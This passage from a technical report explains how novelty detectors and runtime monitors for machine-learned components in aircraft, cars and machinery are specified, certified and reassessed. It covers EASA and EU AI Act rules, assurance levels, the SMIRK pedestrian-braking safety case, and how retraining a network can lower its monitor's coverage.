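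EASA uses "novelty" more narrowly than most machine-learning researchers do. It calls an input an outlier if it lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, and a novelty if it satisfies every parameter but would have been outside the ODD had developers described the ODD properly. If the runway ODD has no parameter for ground cover, an image with snowy fields may be a novelty. Once developers add ground cover and exclude snow, the same image is an outlier, and a rule can reject it if the system can detect the snow. Developers who find a novelty therefore have a reason to correct the ODD as well as to reject the image.

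### The monitoring objectives

EASA sets five connected objectives for monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the runway system.

| Objective | Possible implementation |
|---|---|
| Indicate the level of confidence in each output | A score for each box, checked against measured error rates |
| Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD's ranges and distribution | The landing cone, image properties and a record of recent approaches |
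| Monitor whether outputs stay within the performance limits | A comparison with a satellite position |
| Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level | Rejection of boxes with low scores |
| Record the monitoring results | Flight logs for safety reviews and investigations |

Monitoring performance is the hardest of these because the aircraft does not know the runway's true position in the image. It needs another source of information or an imperfect substitute such as confidence.

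EASA expects developers to detect inputs outside the ODD and to include functions that keep the system safe when they occur. It notes that checking the ODD's boundaries may be relatively simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, where techniques such as an "out of distribution (OoD) discriminator" could be "envisaged". This wording permits a learned novelty detector but does not establish that one is adequate. The objectives do not set a maximum miss rate or require developers to measure how often the detector flags inputs that the network gets wrong, though the safety assessment may make both necessary.

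Some researchers are trying to make the ODD itself easier to check. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define it through the data that the learned component receives. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, calculate its boundary from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition contributes an affinity *αᵢ*, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity is

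*α*(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)),

and a condition is inside the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. If a new condition has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14 to two recorded ones, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66. A threshold of 0.5 would accept it.

The same data always give the same boundary, which makes the check easier to review than a trained network. Developers choose the threshold with the conformal method described earlier and shrink the accepted region until it excludes every known example from outside the ODD. Neither step limits how often the check accepts unknown conditions that it should reject.

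### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal rules in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasts three months and that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

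On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper for a ten-week consultation. According to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3, at which the system has more authority and a person has little or no part in each decision. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned no final decision on it. In the same paper, EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a question that applies directly to a rejection layer whose fallback is the pilot.

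A joint committee of the industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was unfinished when EASA issued its 2024 guidance. The draft describes a development process for learned components, from the ODD and the data to training and integration. Like TR 5469, it initially concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service.

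The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and plans to start with lower-risk applications and build on that experience. The roadmap is a plan rather than an accepted way to show compliance, so it does not specify how well a novelty detector must perform.

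### Assurance levels for a network and its monitor

Aircraft developers decide how rigorously to develop a function based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. ARP4754B, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, uses development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. A function whose failure could by itself cause a catastrophic failure condition needs level A. For large aeroplanes, such a condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it.

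Suppose that an aircraft lands automatically and hits the ground beside the runway if it uses a badly wrong position. The network and its monitor share this catastrophic condition, because the accident requires the network to give the wrong position and the monitor to accept it. If the two are sufficiently independent, ARP4754B gives developers a choice:

| Failure condition | One member alone | One member at the full level | Both members at the same level |
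|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

A member may need a higher level than the table shows if its own failure can have worse effects. For example, if the monitor could trigger a dangerous manoeuvre near the ground, developers would have to assess that as a separate failure condition.

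Independence has to cover both the requirements and the design. A monitor that relies on the network's features would have difficulty meeting this condition. If the monitor and the network share a camera, a frozen image could make both fail, and this single failure would have a catastrophic effect whatever level the developers had assigned to the software. The common-cause analysis in ARP4761A is meant to find such dependencies.

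EASA will initially accept learned components only if none of their parts needs assurance level A or B. This rules out sharing the catastrophic condition between two learned components at level B. The remaining option is a conventional monitor at level A and a network at level C. The monitor could therefore be a comparison with a satellite receiver, but not a learned detector.

Even this arrangement depends on how one reads another EASA limit, which rules out any "assurance level reduction" for items within a learned component. Under a narrow reading, developers may not use a detector in the same component to justify lowering the network's level, but they may still assign levels to whole components at the system level. A strict reading would prevent any monitor from lowering the network's level, so the network would need level A and EASA would not accept it. The narrow reading seems more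 likely, because EASA allows different levels for different learned components in one system.

Detectors trained without labels face a tighter limit, because EASA initially accepts unsupervised learning only at level D. The minimum for a member of a catastrophic condition is level C. The limit would probably apply to an autoencoder, which then could not help a learned network cover a hazardous condition either, because a partner at level D requires the network to be at level B.

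The levels describe how rigorous the development is, so developers still have to meet the probability target. Suppose the aircraft makes one approach per flight hour and the network gives a dangerous position on 1 approach in 10,000. To keep accidents below one per billion flight hours, the monitor may miss only 1 in 100,000 of those errors. By the earlier calculation, a direct test would need the monitor to catch about 300,000 network errors without a miss. That would take about 3 billion approaches, so developers would have to rely mainly on a rule they can justify by analysis.

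### Run-time assurance

ASTM F3269 describes an architecture for relying on such rules. In normal conditions, the aircraft is controlled by a complex function that developers cannot fully verify. A trusted monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. If it is, a switch disconnects the complex function and gives control to a trusted backup. Developers focus their assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

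A drone that must stay above 50 metres shows how they can calculate the monitor's threshold. It descends at up to 5 metres per second, and the monitor and switch together take up to 0.3 seconds. The backup needs another 4 metres to stop the descent, and the altimeter may read 2 metres too high. The monitor must therefore switch when the indicated altitude reaches

50 + 5 × 0.3 + 4 + 2 = 57.5 metres.

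If these figures are right and the trusted parts work, the drone stays above the limit no matter what the complex function does. An assessor can check every term without examining the network.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, applies a similar arrangement to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses wing-mounted cameras to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The monitor checks these estimates together with other signals from the aircraft. One rule raises an alarm only if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds, so that brief disturbances don't trigger it. The backup could estimate the position from the aircraft's previous movement, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

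He and colleagues used simulations to choose limits for an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. They varied its starting position and direction and counted the runs that stayed within each limit. Almost none stayed within 30 feet, and about half stayed within 40 feet. A strict limit would therefore cause many needless interventions, while a loose one could let the aircraft leave the runway. The simulations can show how often the aircraft would exceed each limit, but whether a limit is safe depends on the runway's width and the time needed to stop.

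The example also shows that checking a network's output against fixed limits can miss errors. If the aircraft is 50 feet from the centreline and the network outputs 5 feet, the value is within the limits and passes. The monitor needs another sensor to detect the error, and the architecture allows for one.

A detector for novel images fits this pattern less easily than an altitude check. No instrument measures novelty, and no calculation like the one for the drone connects a novelty score to an accident. An altitude check can act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because descending takes time. But a network may give a good position for one image and a dangerous one for the next, so the detector often has to flag the error immediately. Dario and colleagues point out that conventional monitors need another way to observe the situation, but vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative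 to a neural network.

A learned detector also belongs on the untrusted side of the architecture until it has been verified. Christensen and colleagues left neural OOD detectors out of their method because the detectors would need separate training and assurance, as well as another operational design domain (ODD). A learned monitor for the detector would raise the same problem.

Developers can still use a novelty detector alongside the trusted monitor. The detector could request the backup earlier, but the monitor could switch to the backup even if the detector accepted the image. The safety case would then take no credit for errors that only the detector catches, but it would have to include the harm from needless switching.

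EASA recognises a similar arrangement, which it calls "safety risk mitigation". If developers cannot fully explain a network or complete its learning assurance, they can monitor its output and recover through a traditional backup. The safety assessment may require the protection to be independent of the network. EASA does not let developers use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

### The AI Act

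The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product needs third-party assessment. A safety component can be a part that performs a safety function or a part whose failure endangers people or property. A learned detector could therefore count as a safety component itself, even if developers added it only to guard another network.

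Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The preamble gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when an anomaly occurs or the system leaves predetermined boundaries. A rejection layer closely fits this description, but the Act makes it optional and does not specify how many errors it must catch.

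An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under its aviation law. Aircraft developers therefore do not have to meet Article 15 directly by August 2028. Instead, EASA has to fit the requirements into its own certification process, and NPA 2025-07 is part of that work. The Act applies to cars in a similar way, through their type-approval laws.

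### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers equipment such as warehouse robots. Manufacturers must have an outside body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, even if they follow a harmonised standard. A learned detector that stops a robot when its input is unfamiliar could fall into this category. A fixed distance check would not, even if the robot used a neural network for ordinary navigation.

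It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that learned before sale and no longer changes. The word suggests continued learning, but the reference to machine learning could cover both kinds of network. This matters because most proposed detectors have fixed limits once they enter service.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the limits of a learned control system's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data about safety-related decisions, which manufacturers must keep for a year. These records could help developers find false rejections, but to find misses, somebody would have to compare the detector's decisions with what actually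 happened.

### Assessments and approvals

EASA has examined detectors in research projects. *CoDANN II*, its report with the Swiss company Daedalean, discusses OOD detection in the safety assessment and applies runtime monitoring to a network that detects other aircraft. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing as examples. EASA describes its examples as demonstrators to which developers have partly applied the guidance, so their inclusion does not amount to certification.

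In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised a learned system with a rejection step. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, examines retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. Software first checks whether the photographs are good enough, for example in focus and exposure, and the operator can retake them if they are not. In the main trial, the system could grade the images of about 96% of participants and detected about 87% of those with disease. These figures give the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted images, but not the share of the network's errors that the quality check catches. Poor image quality is also only one kind of unfamiliar input.

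Germany's motor vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021 under UN Regulation 157. The system could drive at up to 60 km/h in slow traffic on suitable motorways, and it returned control to the driver when its permitted conditions no longer held. If the driver did not respond, it stopped the car. The authority approved the whole system, including its checks on operating conditions, rather than a separate novelty detector with a certified miss rate.

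## How is a safety case built, and does it survive retraining?

Standards and authorities leave developers to justify a rejection layer's miss rate in the safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete case of this kind, along with the software and data behind it. SMIRK is a demonstrator that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. It runs only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

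### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a YOLO network that looks for pedestrians. When the network draws a box around a pedestrian, an autoencoder reconstructs the contents of the box, and SMIRK rejects them if the reconstruction error is too high. A few rules then check that the result is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. The car brakes only if every check passes.

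If SMIRK's detector rejects the image, the car does not brake and the driver stays in control, whereas in the emergency brake described earlier, a rejection triggered the brakes. SMIRK's detector guards against "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. It cannot help when the network overlooks a person, and if it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it prevents emergency braking.

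The ODD is deliberately easy. It consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### The argument and its evidence

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, each ending in an argument, and calls for 34 items of evidence in total. The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the detector, meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD.

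| Stage | Claim for SMIRK | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the requirements assigned to it | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and ODD |
| Requirements | The component's requirements follow from the system's | Formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Automated checks, code reviews |
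| Learning | The developers trained a suitable network | Development log, internal tests |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on unseen data | Tests by engineers who did not develop it |
| Deployment | The requirements hold in the complete car, and continue to hold | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis found two ways the system could violate this requirement. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the system brakes without an imminent collision, can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. To address this second hazard, the detector "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The requirement covers only false positives on novel input, so the detector is not required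 to reject a familiar-looking object that the network mistakes for a person.

### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues generated images of eight human figures and five geometric shapes crossing or moving along a road. They trained the network and the autoencoder on three of the adults and used cylinders as examples of non-human objects. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the training images.

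| Measure on the verification set | Limit | Network alone | Network and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, but adding the out-of-distribution detector brought them well below the limit. Within 80 metres, the detector removed 307 of 330 false detections (a detection coverage of 93%), including every false detection of a shape. Rejecting the same number of detections at random would have removed far fewer false ones.

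The detector also rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian, so about nine in ten of its rejections were wrong. This share is high partly because 97% of the test images showed people. On a real road, a larger share of the objects in front of the car might not be people.

All 2,762 of those pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car. The road worker appeared in 2,546 of the images, probably because his work clothes differed from anything in the training images. A novelty detector is supposed to reject unfamiliar inputs, but here that meant not braking for a person. On the internal test set, which had two figures in ordinary clothes, the detector caused only 20 extra misses.

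These rejections matter most in the third row of the table. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in at most one image. This allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the published results apply a limit of 3%. With the detector, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The network alone would have met the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK satisfies all its requirements.

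Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time, including the four drives with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 drives towards a shape, the car never braked. They repeated all 38 drives with the speeds and distances varied by up to 10%, and these passed too.

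Even if the 26 drives towards shapes had all been random demands on the detector, they would only support a probability of failure on demand below about 11%, which is not quite enough for SIL 1. Fewer than 26 drives were demands, because the detector is needed only when the network mistakes the shape for a person.

### Where the argument is weak

Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. The simulated scenes contain only what someone scripted, so the network and detector encountered very little besides people and shapes. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature and every shape had a simpler one, which may have affected the system tests. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

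An earlier version of the autoencoder examined the whole image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but could not pick out shapes because the background dominated its score. The final version examines only the box, and it is unclear how well it would detect that the car had left its ODD.

A safety case for an independent rejection layer needs the five claims described at the start, and a sixth claim that the first five stay true over time. The last column of the table shows how each claim can fail.

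| Claim | Evidence | How the argument can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the hazard | Hazard analysis, a numerical target for harm | The layer has to detect novelty, but familiar errors cause accidents |
| The layer catches enough of the model's errors | Miss rate on representative errors | Developers chose the errors used in the tests |
| The program works as designed | Code review, proof, timing tests | The program is correct but the learned limits are wrong |
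| The layer is independent of the model | Analysis of shared causes, measured overlap of failures | Both use the same camera or training data |
| The fallback is safe | Tests of the complete system, including false rejections | The driver does not know that a rejection has occurred |
| The other claims remain true | Reassessment after changes, records from use | A monitor is offered as proof that nothing has changed |

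SMIRK has problems with the first claim because its limits do not come from a tolerable accident rate. Its 93% accuracy requirement, for instance, comes from a worked example in AMLAS. Kläs and colleagues recommend arguing separately that the rate of dangerous failures is below a numerical target and that developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Under the second argument, developers cannot leave an easily corrected fault in place just because the system already meets its target.

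The hazard that SMIRK's detector is meant to prevent also changed during the project. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes the detector as protection against missed pedestrians, with a handover to the driver when it rejects an input. In the 2022 safety case, the detector is meant to prevent ghost braking instead. A change like this can make a previously safe response dangerous, so developers have to repeat the hazard analysis even if the detector's program stays the same.

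SMIRK's safety case includes a claim that the people who tested the network were independent, but no such claim about the autoencoder used as the out-of-distribution detector. The autoencoder and the network use the same camera and were trained on the same images, and the autoencoder receives only the parts of an image that the network has put in a bounding box. An assessor could not treat the autoencoder as an independent channel without further evidence.

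The fallback also has two weaknesses. SMIRK has no display or warning for the driver, so the driver doesn't learn of a rejection. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK also ignores it for the rest of the encounter. If the detector wrongly rejects the first image of a pedestrian, the car will not brake for that person, even if every later image would have passed.

The argument that SMIRK will remain safe in operation relies largely on the detector and rules that check for unusual inputs. But a change they fail to detect would make that claim false. The evidence also covers only one trained network, one autoencoder and one threshold. The 2021 paper describes plans for a later version that would retrain its networks every night and share the results with other cars.

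### A better driver in a less safe car

The driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues shows how much retraining a network can change its monitor's detection coverage. They saved the network that drove the simulated car at five stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It used LiDAR (laser) readings to check whether the car could still stop in time.

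Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each trip to check whether the monitor would have prevented the crash. In the default traffic, with 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Detection coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
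|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the car with the monitor became no safer. Over 100 kilometres, the second-stage network would have caused 50 crashes on its own, and the monitor would have prevented 38 of them. The fifth-stage network would have caused 29, and the monitor would have prevented about 17. About 12 crashes remained in both cases because the extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could already prevent.

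When the number of other vehicles was doubled, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A developer who had measured coverage on the second version and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 for the fifth, which is 39% too low.

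In general, if a network's rate of dangerous errors changes from *a*₁ to *a*₂ and the monitor's coverage from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the update makes the pair safer only if

*a*₂(1 − *c*₂) < *a*₁(1 − *c*₁).

In the default traffic, the network's crash rate fell by a factor of 1.72, but the share of crashes the monitor missed rose by a factor of 1.79, from 24% to 43%.

The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on up to 600 trips. But the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 crashes per kilometre could easily be chance, and the average over all traffic levels is better evidence that the car became less safe. All five versions came from a single training run, so another run might have produced different results.

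The experiment does not count accidents that the monitor might cause. In the default traffic, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.5% to 0.8% of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.6% means one false alarm every 17 seconds on average, and on a real road some of these would lead to rear-end collisions.

Terrosi and colleagues caution that their figures do not carry over to real vehicles, because the simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product would. The experiment shows that an improved network can make the pair less safe, but not how often this happens. A safety case therefore can't assume that it won't happen.

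### Why an update affects the detector

The monitor in this experiment was highly independent of the network because it had its own sensor and a fixed program. A learned detector usually depends more on the network. Retraining changes the network's internal features, so developers have to recalculate the class means of a Mahalanobis detector or the limits of a box detector. SMIRK's autoencoder does not use internal features, but it would receive different images if the retrained network drew wider bounding boxes.

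Some detectors learn their task from the network's performance. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe such a detector for a network that reads road signs in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. They add haze and blur to the images at several strengths, alone and in combination, and measure the network's accuracy under each condition. Above 70% accuracy the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must slow down, and below 40% it must stop driving itself. A second network learns to predict the appropriate response from an image.

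Suppose the road-sign network is 65% accurate in moderate haze, and retraining raises this to 75%. The correct response changes from slowing down to driving normally, so the old detector would slow the car unnecessarily. If retraining made the network worse in haze, the old detector might let the car drive too fast.

Vardal and colleagues therefore include the detector in their update process. When monitoring reveals a change in the system or its surroundings, developers assess its effect and decide how to respond. They then retrain the network, repeat the parts of AMLAS that the change affects, rebuild the detector and update the safety case. Terrosi and colleagues go further on testing and conclude that developers must measure the performance of the network and monitor together every time the learned part changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing them separately.

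### Reducing the work of reassessment

A fixed regression set is a collection of scenes that developers rerun after every update, including scenes on which earlier versions failed. The correct labels stay the same, so a rerun requires only computing time. But a collection of old failures contains few of the errors that retraining introduces. If retraining corrects 60 of 100 known errors and introduces 30 on scenes outside the set, developers can use the set to test whether the detector catches the remaining 40 errors, but not the 30 new ones.

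Adding a large random sample of labelled scenes helps, because some of the new errors will appear in it, but the comparison may still be inconclusive. Suppose the old pair lets 10 dangerous errors through in 100,000 scenes and the new pair lets through 8, of which 3 are the same. The update has removed 7 undetected errors and added 5, and chance could easily produce that difference. If a network steers the car, the set also has to consist of simulated drives, like the 2,400 scenarios in the driving experiment, because recorded images can't show where a new version would have taken the car.

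In a staged release, developers install the update in a few vehicles before the rest. Suppose the target is at most one dangerous failure per million kilometres. A thousand cars that each drive 50 kilometres a day will cover 3 million kilometres in 60 days. If none fails dangerously in that time, the developers can claim the target with 95% confidence. If the updated network fails ten times as often as the target allows, the first failure will occur after about two days on average, before the other cars have received the update. This approach limits the harm from a bad update but is far too slow for a network that changes every night.

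Developers can first run the new network and detector in the background while the old version controls the car. This safely measures how often the new detector rejects ordinary scenes. It shows little about a network that steers, because the old version's driving determines which situations arise.

Records from use can also reduce the number of new tests, provided that the assessor already has some reason to trust the pair. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for a limited belief and assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits it. Suppose that the assessor has confidence *θ* that the pair's pfd is at most *ε*. After *n* demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is no higher than a larger limit *b* is at least

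*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

If *θ* is 90%, *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 1,000, then 830 demands without a failure give 95% confidence. The earlier calculation, which used no prior belief, required 2,995. If *θ* is only 50%, the method requires 3,270 demands, so it doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

After an update, the assessor has to justify *θ* again. If the assessor was 95% confident that the old pair's pfd was at most *ε*, and is 95% confident that the update made the pair no worse, confidence in the new pair is at least 90%. The second figure is harder to justify, because the driving experiment shows that a better network is not sufficient evidence that the pair is no worse. Terrosi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles by Zhao and colleagues on this point, and say that a strong argument that an update has not made the pair worse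 would be very desirable. It would greatly simplify safety arguments from operational testing.

### When the world changes instead

A detector's coverage can also fall even when the software hasn't changed. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the correct answer for each input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A loose camera mounting that vibrates more than before can cause this shift, as can a program that reports temperatures in Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit. Coverage falls if more of the model's errors then occur in conditions where the detector is weak, as box abstraction was in heavy noise.

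Kläs and colleagues account for gradual change by letting *q*, the chance of use outside the ODD, vary with time. In their stop-sign example, developers estimate its growth from fleet records and from how often the authorities have changed traffic signs. The limit on undetected errors is 0.002. Suppose that tests support an error rate of 0.001 inside the ODD, the safety case assumes no detector catches use outside it, and *q* grows from zero by 0.0005 a year. The bound on unsafe outcomes is then 0.001(1 − *q*) + *q*, which reaches the limit after two years, so the safety case expires then even if the software never changes.

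Developers can record the rejection rate without knowing the correct answers, and a sudden rise may mean that a camera is dirty or that the surroundings have changed. The rejection rate does not reveal misses, because an accepted error looks like any other accepted input. To find misses, someone has to label a random sample of accepted images. If 3,000 images contain no dangerous error, the rate of such errors among accepted images is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but only for the period that the sample covers. If the sample reveals a problem, developers will often retrain the network and then have to measure the detector's miss rate again.
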